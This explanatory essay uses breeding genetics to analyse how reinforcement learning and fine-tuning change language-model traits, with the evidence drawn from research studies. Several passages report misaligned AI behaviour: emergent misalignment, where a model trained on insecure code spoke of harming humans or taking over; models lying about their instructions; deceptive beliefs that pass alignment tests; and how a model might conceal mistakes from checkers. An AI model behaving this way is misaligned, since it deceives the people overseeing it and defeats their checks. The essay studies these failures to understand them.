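Much larger models may follow a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating. The later training stages may have stalled on these behaviours, or may never have selected for them. The researchers caution that other model families and future versions of Gemini may differ.

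Training can continue even when the judge misses a trait. Suppose four answers in a group score 0.901 and four score 0.899 because of a trivial difference in style. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the answers get weights of about +1 and −1, just as they would if half had passed and half had failed. Training could then make large changes to style while leaving unsafe behaviour unchanged.

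The reward can also keep rising after a trait has levelled off. Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a small model through 20 updates on mathematics problems. The features that changed steadily at first had mostly levelled off by the third to fifth update, while the share of correct answers kept growing. A rising reward therefore doesn't guarantee that training is still changing the behaviour developers care about.

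## Why do traits change that nobody selected?

A trait that nobody selected can change because it tends to occur together with a selected trait. Breeders call this a correlated response. A breeder who chooses tall plants usually gets heavier ones too, and a developer who rewards correct answers may get a model that agrees more with its users. How much the second trait changes depends on how closely it is correlated with the first, and preventing that change slows progress on the first.

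### Lande's equation

The breeder's equation covers a single trait. Russell Lande's extension to several traits, mentioned earlier, is

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists the selection gradients, which measure how strongly fitness depends on each trait when the others stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. In the notation of *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance*, G_ii is the genetic variance of trait i, and G_ij is its genetic covariance with trait j. For two traits, the equation becomes

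Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* splits each line into two parts. The term with the trait's own variance is the direct response, and the term with the covariance is the indirect, or correlated, response.

Suppose both traits have a genetic variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. A selection gradient of 0.4 on the first trait alone raises it by 0.4 and the second by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To hold the second trait still, the breeder has to select against it with a gradient of −0.2. This also lowers the first trait by 0.1, so it rises by only 0.3. The table repeats the calculation for larger covariances.

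| Genetic covariance | Selection on the second trait | Change in the first trait | Change in the second trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | −0.36 | 0.076 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

If both traits have a variance of 1, their covariance equals their correlation, r, and a breeder who holds the second trait constant keeps a fraction 1 − r² of the original response in the first. At a correlation of 0.5 the breeder keeps three quarters of the progress, and at 0.9 less than a fifth. If the correlation is perfect, no selection can separate the traits, because the difference between them is the same in every individual. *Visualizing Genetic Constraints* (Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues, 2013) uses the term "genetic constraint" for a direction like this, in which a population has no genetic variation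 and so cannot respond. The constraint holds even when each trait varies a great deal.

Gaydos and colleagues also show why the selection gradient differs from the selection differential. Suppose that individuals above a certain height never reproduce. The parents of the next generation are then shorter than average, and also lighter, because height and weight are correlated. Weight therefore has a selection differential, but its gradient is zero because an individual's weight did not affect whether it reproduced. Someone who only compared the parents with the rest of the population could not tell which trait selection had acted on.

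### The dispute over Belyaev's foxes

Genetic covariance has two main causes. One variant may affect both traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy, or two variants may sit so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both. Recombination gradually separates neighbouring variants, but it cannot separate the effects of a single variant. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, describe a cross of chickens in which several traits linked to domestication at first seemed to come from the same places in the genome. More generations of recombination showed that the traits came from separate places near each other. The covariances in G can therefore change over time.

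The best-known and most disputed example of a correlated response is the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's experiment with silver foxes. In 1959 he began breeding them for tameness alone, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His team put a hand into each cage and bred from the foxes that reacted with the least fear. Within about ten generations some foxes sought human company, and the team also reported floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Soubki and colleagues use the foxes to illustrate what reinforcement learning might do to a language model.

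Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where farmers had bred unusually friendly foxes since the late 1800s. They accept that Belyaev's selection made the foxes tamer and attribute the speed of the change to standing variation. But they doubt that the other traits followed from tameness, because most had already appeared on the Canadian farms.

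The published frequencies are also weaker evidence than the story suggests. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. But ears stayed floppy for longer than usual in 0.23% of the selected foxes and 0.17% of the unselected ones. Chance can produce large differences between small populations, and Lord and colleagues found no data on whether the tamest individual foxes were also the most likely to have these traits.

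Gleeson and Wilson (2023) summarise the replies in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. Melinda Zeder argued that signs of domestication in the founding foxes do not disprove that domestication has a typical set of traits. That is right, but it does not show that selecting for tameness produced those traits in the Russian foxes. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but considers the critics' criteria too restrictive. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that nobody had yet tested the idea rigorously.

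Other animals offer some support for a correlated response. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that selecting wild-caught rats for tameness also changed their physiology and brain chemistry, though Lord and colleagues note that the rats came from a population already living close to people. *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* reports that the wild ancestor of the chicken also changed in its play-like behaviour, which nobody had selected.

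Gleeson and Wilson propose a third explanation, that captivity changes which animals reproduce. For example, males no longer compete for mates in the same way, and food and predators affect reproduction differently. Selection could then change several traits directly, even if they are not genetically associated. The foxes are good evidence that standing variation allows a fast response, but only weak evidence that selecting for one trait changed the others. Several lines selected in the same way would be more convincing, because chance should not change them all in the same direction.

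### Trait hitchhiking in language models

Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for a change in a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. In their first experiment with a language model, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on four-option arithmetic questions. Most prompts included a hint, such as a remark that someone had suggested option D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Between runs, they varied how often the hint was right, and they trained some models with no hints.

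They then tested each model on 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. The measure is 0 if hints make no difference and 1 if the model always copies them. The design of the questions determines the middle columns of the table.

| How often the training hint was right | Average reward for copying it | Average reward for guessing among the other three options | Copying of wrong hints after training |
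|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Almost none |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Almost none |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | Nearly always |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | Nearly always |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | Nearly always |

Copying a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing at random. When hints are right more often than that, copying covaries positively with reward among answers that would otherwise be guesses. Working out the sum would earn 1 every time, so copying could spread only because the model often got the sums wrong by itself. When hints were right half the time, training produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint, even though always copying would get half the training questions wrong.

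Copying a useful hint makes an answer more likely to be correct, so training selected copying directly, even though nobody intended it to. This differs slightly from the example of height and weight, where weight changed because it was associated with height. Neither the covariance in the Price equation nor a selection differential distinguishes direct selection from mere association. The difference matters to a developer, who can stop direct selection by changing what earns reward. Here, making the hints uninformative was enough to stop it.

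In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 32,768 separate features, and tracked the five most positively correlated with correct answers, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so a given answer always produced the same feature readings.

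Features that correlated positively with reward generally rose over 20 updates, those that correlated negatively generally fell, and the other five ended close to where they started. The researchers had measured the correlations before training began, so the result could have come out differently. This suggests that developers could predict before training which way a trait will move by checking whether it correlates with reward in the starting model. The correlations did not predict the size or timing of the changes, which varied too much between features.

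### What the close agreement tests

In the hint experiment, the final estimate from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured change under every training condition. For the ten internal features that correlated with reward, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Because the equation is an identity, these comparisons mostly test the sampling.

The estimate and the measurement came from separate samples. For the estimate, Soubki and colleagues took answers the model gave before an update and calculated how much more or less probable the update made each one. For the measurement, they generated new answers before and after the update. A mismatch could have revealed a mistake in the code, too few answers, or an old sample that lacked answers the update made common.

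Missing answers did become a problem when training changed all the layers and the models compared were three updates apart. The average of ω, an answer's new probability divided by its old one, should be 1, but in the three runs it was 0.94, 0.57 and 0.26. This suggests that the samples contained too few of the answers that had gained the most probability. The ω values, used as weights, were also so uneven that 512 answers carried about as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. An audit that relies on old answers therefore works best when the model has changed little.

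The same experiment shows why it is useful to separate selection from transmission. One internal feature was positively correlated with correct answers, yet its average level fell in all three runs. In the first run, selection raised the average by about 0.10 because answers with high readings became more common. But the model also began to produce weaker readings for the same answers, which lowered the average by about 0.14. Fresh samples confirmed both effects. The falling average alone would have wrongly suggested that training was selecting against the feature.

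Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward. The earlier approximation for small steps gives the cost. Let r be the task reward, s the trait score and λ the size of the penalty. The trait then changes in proportion to

Cov(r, s) − λ Var(s)

and it stays still if λ = Cov(r, s)/Var(s). At that setting, the task reward improves in proportion to

Var(r) − λ Cov(r, s) = Var(r) × (1 − ρ²)

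where ρ is the correlation between reward and trait among answers to the same prompt. This is the same fraction as in Lande's equation. A penalty that exactly holds a trait still costs a quarter of the progress at a correlation of 0.5 and all of it at a correlation of 1. The calculation assumes that developers can score the trait accurately. It also ignores the effects of shared weights.

### Traits that belong to a character

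Some changes appear in situations unrelated to the training examples, as in emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks. It then wrote about wanting to harm humans or take over the world.

Soubki and colleagues propose trait hitchhiking as one way emergent misalignment could occur. This is plausible when the rewarded answers themselves show the broader misalignment. Hitchhiking alone does not explain the misalignment that follows training on insecure code, because programs with security holes contain nothing about harming people.

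Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), and credit the general idea to earlier writers. In their account, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which answers the user. To predict what a training example will do, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training makes the Assistant more like that character, including in ways the example didn't show. Traits that go together in the pretraining text therefore change together.

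A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the Assistant is a careful programmer with 95% probability and a saboteur with 5%. Without being asked, the careful programmer leaves a security hole in 2% of programs and the saboteur in 80%. After one insecure program, the probability of the saboteur is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 68%

If the saboteur expresses hostility towards people in half of relevant conversations and the careful programmer never does, the rate of hostility rises from 2.5% to about 34%, even though the example contained no hostility.

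Suppose instead that the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, and that both characters comply 90% of the time. The program is no evidence about which character wrote it, so the probability of the saboteur stays at 5%. This corresponds to inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the training answers the same but add a request for the bad behaviour to the prompts. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code in this way did not become broadly misaligned. They compare the method to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying.

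In the terms of Lande's equation, a penalty adds selection against the second trait, whereas inoculation prompting weakens the association between the traits. If it works as Marks and colleagues propose, developers could avoid much of the drawback of a penalty. However, a simpler explanation for the result is that the model may have learned to behave badly only when prompted to, and the later tests did not include such a prompt.

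Evidence from inside models supports the persona account more directly. In GPT-4o, one internal feature strongly controlled emergent misalignment, and researchers could increase or reduce the misalignment by adjusting it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning had apparently made an existing character more prominent, which looks like selection on standing variation, though the variation is among characters rather than among answers to one prompt. This may be why supervised fine-tuning on outside text can resemble selection, even though it fits the breeding comparison poorly at the level of answers.

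Researchers could also test the account's predictions. For example, developers could train a model to keep its instructions confidential by having it either deny that it has any or say that it can't share them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that training the model to give it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in other situations.

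### How complete is the persona account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, the model has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. They also consider a middle view, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters.

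A model trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics illustrates the middle view. It might learn to play a character who knows the results and lies about them, or it might switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character is lying, but the user still gets a misleading answer. Someone who checked only whether the Assistant was honest would miss the problem.

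Some evidence suggests that post-training changes more than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The preference had therefore spread beyond the Assistant's own lines, though the Assistant's traits may simply have leaked into other characters.

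Researchers have also found a few internal features that exist only after post-training, under 1% of the total in one comparison. Some of these relate to refusal, so even a small share could matter for safety. Marks and colleagues add that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is. They think much more post-training could make the account less accurate, though they saw no clear sign of this during 2025.

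Another weakness is that the account can explain awkward cases too easily. Marks and colleagues attribute some strange mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a model trying to portray a human-like character but lacking the ability. That may be true, but almost any unhuman behaviour could be explained as a poor portrayal. Experiments in which the account predicts a difference in advance provide more convincing evidence.

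### Selecting for a test score

Developers and customers also choose between whole models, often by their test scores. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a population of models under this kind of selection. Each model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has one number for how well it scores on an alignment test and another for how much good or harm it does in the world. Models with higher test scores have more descendants, while the good or harm their beliefs do has no direct effect on reproduction.

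The main setting is the correlation between score and value, ρ. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. When both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

Before selection, the deceptive share of beliefs is 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1. Selection that only removed low-scoring beliefs would double each share, because half of all beliefs score above zero. In the simulation with ρ at 0, the deceptive share reached about 35%, and average value hardly changed, as expected from Lande's equation when the covariance is zero. With ρ at 1, deceptive beliefs disappeared and average value rose to about 0.40.

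Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but had little effect on where it ended up. These models passed on exact copies of their beliefs, so selection could only change how common each starting set was. Eicher then added mutation by replacing beliefs at random. Under equally strong selection, the average test score was 0.70 without mutation and 0.96 with it. In the version with mutation, the beliefs came from three groups, one of which scored well but did harm. Average value stayed slightly below zero and was a little lower under strong selection than under weak.

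When the harmful, high-scoring group supplied 10% of the available beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. This is not evidence of a threefold increase, because the 10% counts only that group, while the 32% counts every belief that scored well and did harm, including those from the other groups.

Eicher also tried improving the test. Making the score track value more closely over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. On its own, adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs slightly lowered average value. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised average value and barely changed test scores. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary.

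A simulation like this can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a result, and which assumptions matter most. Here the correlation between score and value mattered far more than the strength of selection. The simulation cannot show that real models hold beliefs of this kind, since Eicher put the harmful, high-scoring ones in from the start. It also cannot provide the correlation for any actual safety test, which researchers would have to estimate by comparing models' test scores with their behavior once people are using them.

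## Can training create behaviour the base model did not have?

Training can make a model reliably do things it had never done in hundreds or even thousands of earlier attempts. Where researchers could trace the new behaviour, it was mostly a new combination of skills the model already had, or it relied on text from outside the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually does less, mainly turning occasional successes into frequent ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a program can check the answer, so it concerns skills rather than dispositions.

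### What it means to lack a behaviour

A language model gives every answer some probability, so strictly speaking it already has almost any behaviour that it could express in text. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers are so improbable that nobody would see one in any realistic number of attempts.

In practice, researchers therefore sample k answers to each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one answer is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems solved this way. Pass@1 is ordinary first-try accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems that the model solves only occasionally.

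If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds once in 200 tries would fail 128 times in a row about 53% of the time. Failing every try therefore only sets an upper limit on the model's success rate. The usual 95% limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is the success rate at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance. It is 2.3% for 128 tries and 0.037% for 8,192. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, treat any success rate below about 2.3% as incapability, so they would count a model that succeeds once in 50 tries as incapable.

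Allowing very many tries creates the opposite problem, because a model may guess the right answer. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this by reading the worked solutions. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that a base model had answered correctly. On AIME they found one for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case. Guessing therefore explains few of these successes, although the AIME sample was tiny.

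### Better first answers, but fewer problems solved

Yue and colleagues make the best-known case that reinforcement learning only changes how likely a model's existing behaviours are. They used the GRPO algorithm to train a 7-billion-parameter base model on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, first try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, first try | New problems, 256 tries |
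|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, first-try accuracy more than quadrupled, yet the model solved slightly fewer problems when it had 256 tries.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one in 20% of tries and the other in 2%. Its pass@1 is 11% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to about 61%. Pass@1 rises because the model more reliably solves a problem it could already solve.

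Yue and colleagues also compared which problems models could solve before and after training. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

It is safer to conclude that these reinforcement learning methods added very little to pass@256 than that they always lower it. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms at an earlier stage of training, one raised the score by about half a percentage point.

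Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses question by question, which reveals changes that an average can hide. They compared a small model called ProRL with the model it started from, using up to 8,192 tries per question in most tests. Both versions solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. The trained version solved 48 that the starting version did not, and failed on 175 that the starting version had solved. The starting version had already learned from a stronger model's answers, those of DeepSeek-R1, so it was not strictly a base model.

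Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 tries on average, a test of 8,192 tries will include a success 63% of the time. If the same model were tested twice, that question would look lost 23% of the time and gained equally often. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

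The tests on single kinds of puzzle are easier to interpret. On hard graph-colouring problems, the starting model succeeded on the first try 12% of the time, and the trained model did so 96% of the time. With 2,048 tries, both solved every problem. Here training made rare successes common, as selection would. On puzzles that ask for the total number of legs in a group of animals, training raised first-try accuracy from 4% to 28%. But with 1,024 tries, the starting model solved 40% of the puzzles and the trained model solved only 30%.

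### Why pure selection would not lose solutions

The losses fit the comparison with breeding poorly, because pure selection would make rare solutions easier to find. Under the reward formula described earlier, the probability of every correct answer to a prompt rises by the same factor. With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.2, a model that solved a problem in 0.1% of tries before training would solve it in about 13% afterwards. Wu and colleagues prove that if the formula held separately for each question, pass@k could not fall at any k.

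Real training differs from the formula in at least two ways that could make a model lose solutions. All the answers depend on the same weights, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. And if a rare solution never turns up during training, rewards can't reinforce it, and the model may lose it as the weights change.

The tests may also exaggerate the losses. At each step, both teams sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together held 95% of the probability. An answer that needed a less likely token could not appear, however many samples they took. As training concentrates probability on fewer tokens, the test may miss more solutions that the model could still produce under other settings. Yue and colleagues partly addressed this by making the trained model's choices more random, until its output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained model still solved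 fewer problems than the base model, so reduced variety is probably only part of the explanation.

Training on answers from outside had a different effect. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and problems. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, reinforcement learning solved 41% on the first try and supervised fine-tuning solved 36%. With 256 tries, supervised fine-tuning solved 67% and reinforcement learning 55%, compared with 63% for the starting model. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of tries. The comparison with migration would predict this, since outside solutions can contain methods that the model hardly ever used.

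### From no successes to a perfect score

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, took a model from no successes to a perfect score without giving it anyone else's solutions. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the pretraining text could not have contained any solutions in that language. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

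The starting model, which had 4 billion weights and had already learned to follow instructions, failed all 128 tries at each of the 100 test puzzles. Given these 12,800 failures, its average success rate was probably below 0.023%, or about one in 4,300. This is a much tighter limit than 128 tries give for any single puzzle.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every answer earned zero, which left nothing to select. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases each program passed. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when complete solutions were still very rare. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and training could continue. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, before its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

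Partial credit works here because the failed programs differed in how badly they failed. Selecting the better failures moved the model until it occasionally produced complete solutions. Each step used 768 answers, so a success rate of even 0.5% would supply about four complete solutions per step. Similarly, a breeder who wants a trait that does not vary in the herd can select for one that does vary and leads towards it.

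The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. In another experiment, the researchers tried two equally difficult series of easier puzzles as preparation. The series on recognising patterns led to near-complete success on the original family, but the series on comparing numbers did not, so practice at the right level of difficulty was not enough without the right skill.

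In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models from scratch, so they could control what the models learned before reinforcement learning. The pretraining data consisted of arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

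Reinforcement learning improved first-try accuracy on problems of up to ten operations, but never improved the score at 128 tries. When the researchers trained the model on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve occasionally, it could then also solve problems that it had previously failed in 128 tries. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on much harder problems, which the model almost never solved, did not produce such gains.

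In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining text that used a certain kind of story. These examples were all simple, with only two operations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for solving much longer problems in the same kind of story. This training failed when such stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, but worked when they made up 1%, even for problems with 20 operations. This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning needs standing variation, and that a very small amount may not be enough.

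Training on solutions from a teacher can give a model abilities it lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a three-round method. In each round, the researchers found problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 tries. They fine-tuned the model on solutions to 20 of these problems, written with guidance on checking one's work and trying several approaches, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, the curriculum method raised the average score at 256 tries by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

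Before training, the models had failed on 538 problems in total, counting each model separately. Afterwards they solved 226 of these but failed on 350 problems overall, so they must have lost 38 that they could solve before. Sixty solutions per model cannot have included answers to all the newly solved problems. The solutions more likely taught a general way of working, which reinforcement learning then made reliable.

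There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. For one model, the reported percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, not 86. Another model had learned from DeepSeek-R1 yet solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first try, possibly because its answers were cut short or in the wrong format. If so, some of the gains may come from complete, correctly formatted answers rather than better mathematics. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with puzzles and had to clean up the starting model's answers, which were often in a form the checker would have rejected.

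### Are the new behaviours made of old skills?

If training works mainly by recombination, a model should be able to learn a new behaviour when it already has the parts, and fail when it doesn't. Breeding similarly combines helpful variants that were spread across different founders.

Modest improvements in each step of a problem can make a complete solution much more likely. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and would probably fail in all of 128 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, a little over double, the probability of a complete solution rises about 69-fold to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

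Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of calculation, including one based on a coded number line and another on the rotors of an Enigma machine. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the starting models had failed 128 times, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. On the problems in that 22.6%, their success rate averaged about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also predicted its accuracy on whole problems well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

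Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, while Yue and colleagues might call the same change better use of an old one. The disagreement is partly about words, since both could accept that the model could already perform each step but almost never completed all five, and that it now often does. In the same experiment, some Llama and Gemma models became worse at single operations that they had previously done well.

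*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* traces step by step how a model develops a new behaviour. The researchers pretrained a model on an artificial language with rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters. The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter in at most 256 tokens. The hardest strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within that limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, but after reinforcement learning it found solutions within 16 tries.

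The trained model succeeded by merging several steps into one. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in a single move. The pretraining text contained the separate rules but not the merged move. Early in training, most successful answers applied one rule at a time. Merged moves grew more common after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single-rule moves by about 12,500.

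Training only on successful answers worked less well, because those answers often contained invalid moves that happened not to spoil the result. Suppose four of eight answers succeed, and an invalid move appears in one success and three failures. Training only on the successes still teaches the model that move, whereas GRPO makes the move less likely because it is more common among the failures.

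The merged moves are new by any ordinary standard, but they consist entirely of old rules. The token limit creates much of the difficulty, so with a higher limit the pretrained model might have solved some of the same strings slowly. The clearest discovery was therefore a shorter method. The researchers found something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits.

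Having the parts of a behaviour is not always enough for training to produce it. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates two questions one could ask about a model before training it.

| Can it do each step? | Does it ever produce a full solution? | What Qu expects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reinforcement learning makes full solutions more common |
| Yes | Rarely or never | The model may need examples of combining the steps, easier tasks or partial credit |
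| No | Rarely or never | The model needs to learn the missing steps, usually from new text |
| No | Yes | The list of steps is probably wrong, or the model has memorised answers or found a shortcut |

Qu tested the scheme on artificial tasks with three small models. Some models could perform every step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a full solution during training. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps was enough for occasional success, and reinforcement learning then led to substantial gains.

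In breeding, sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, whether or not the result is useful. Training has no such automatic process, so a model has to produce a combination itself before reward can favour it. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the models that benefited could apparently chain the steps once they made fewer mistakes, whereas Qu's models made few mistakes in the steps but could not combine them.

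Sun and colleagues also tested recombination on a second set of tasks, which involved writing programs to simulate bouncing balls. They trained a model on versions with one complication each, such as a moving container or gravity. After training, it solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two of these complications, compared with almost none before. But it still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising a special starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly.

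On balance, recombination explains these results better than either pure reweighting or creation from nothing. But one can describe any text as a combination of words the model already knew, so the explanation is informative only when researchers specify the parts before training and check whether the model has them. The tests using the artificial language and the invented systems of calculation meet that standard, but most tests on ordinary mathematics do not, because nobody knows exactly what the model learned in pretraining.

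### Measuring how much is already there

Testing whether a model succeeds within a set number of tries gives a yes-or-no answer that depends on the number chosen. The program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, described earlier, gives a graded answer instead. The longer the program a model needs to reach a certain score, the less of the ability is already in the model.

For a single answer, the two measures are closely related. Suppose a model gives the right answer about once in 1,024 attempts. A program could run the model with a fixed sequence of random choices and use about 10 bits to specify which attempt to keep. For an answer that appears once in a million attempts, it would need about 20 bits. A short program can therefore produce rare behaviour, even if reinforcement learning would never find it. But a program for a whole task also has to work on new problems, so it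 cannot just list which attempts to keep.

A 151-kilobyte program, which could be enough for some of the tasks studied, is about as long as 25,000 words of plain English, so it could hold detailed instructions and many examples. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, more than 90,000 times as much. The program therefore adds little information compared with what the weights contain.

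But program length ignores running time. The rules of Sun and colleagues' puzzles, a puzzle generator and a reinforcement learning algorithm might together make a fairly short program. Running it would turn a model that never solved the puzzles into one that nearly always does. Measured by length alone, the ability would then count as almost entirely present at the start, even though finding it took hundreds of thousands of attempts. What training will achieve depends on both how much information is missing and how long it would take to find.

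In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nobody had found the argument before, so the result shows that models can go beyond the text they learned from. But it does not show whether the decisive ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a long search while the model worked on the problem. To find out, researchers would have to give earlier versions of the model the same problem and the same number of attempts.

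### Would the same be true of dispositions?

Pass@k is a poor measure of dispositions. One correct proof in 256 tries is enough to solve a problem, because a checker can pick it out, but a model that tells the truth in one conversation out of 256 is not honest in any useful sense.

It is also unclear whether dispositions have parts that multiply, as the steps of a calculation do. Concealing a mistake takes several skills, such as noticing that someone will check the work, predicting what they will look at and writing a plausible account. Training could improve each of these until a model that could never conceal a mistake became able to. None of these experiments measured whether such a model would then tend to conceal mistakes.

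The closest evidence comes from the experiment on political opinions. GRPO could not restore a balance in some copies of a model that almost always took one side, but training on supplied answers could. This fits the results for skills. However, the model only had to choose from a short list of opinions, which is much simpler than being honest or cautious in many different situations.

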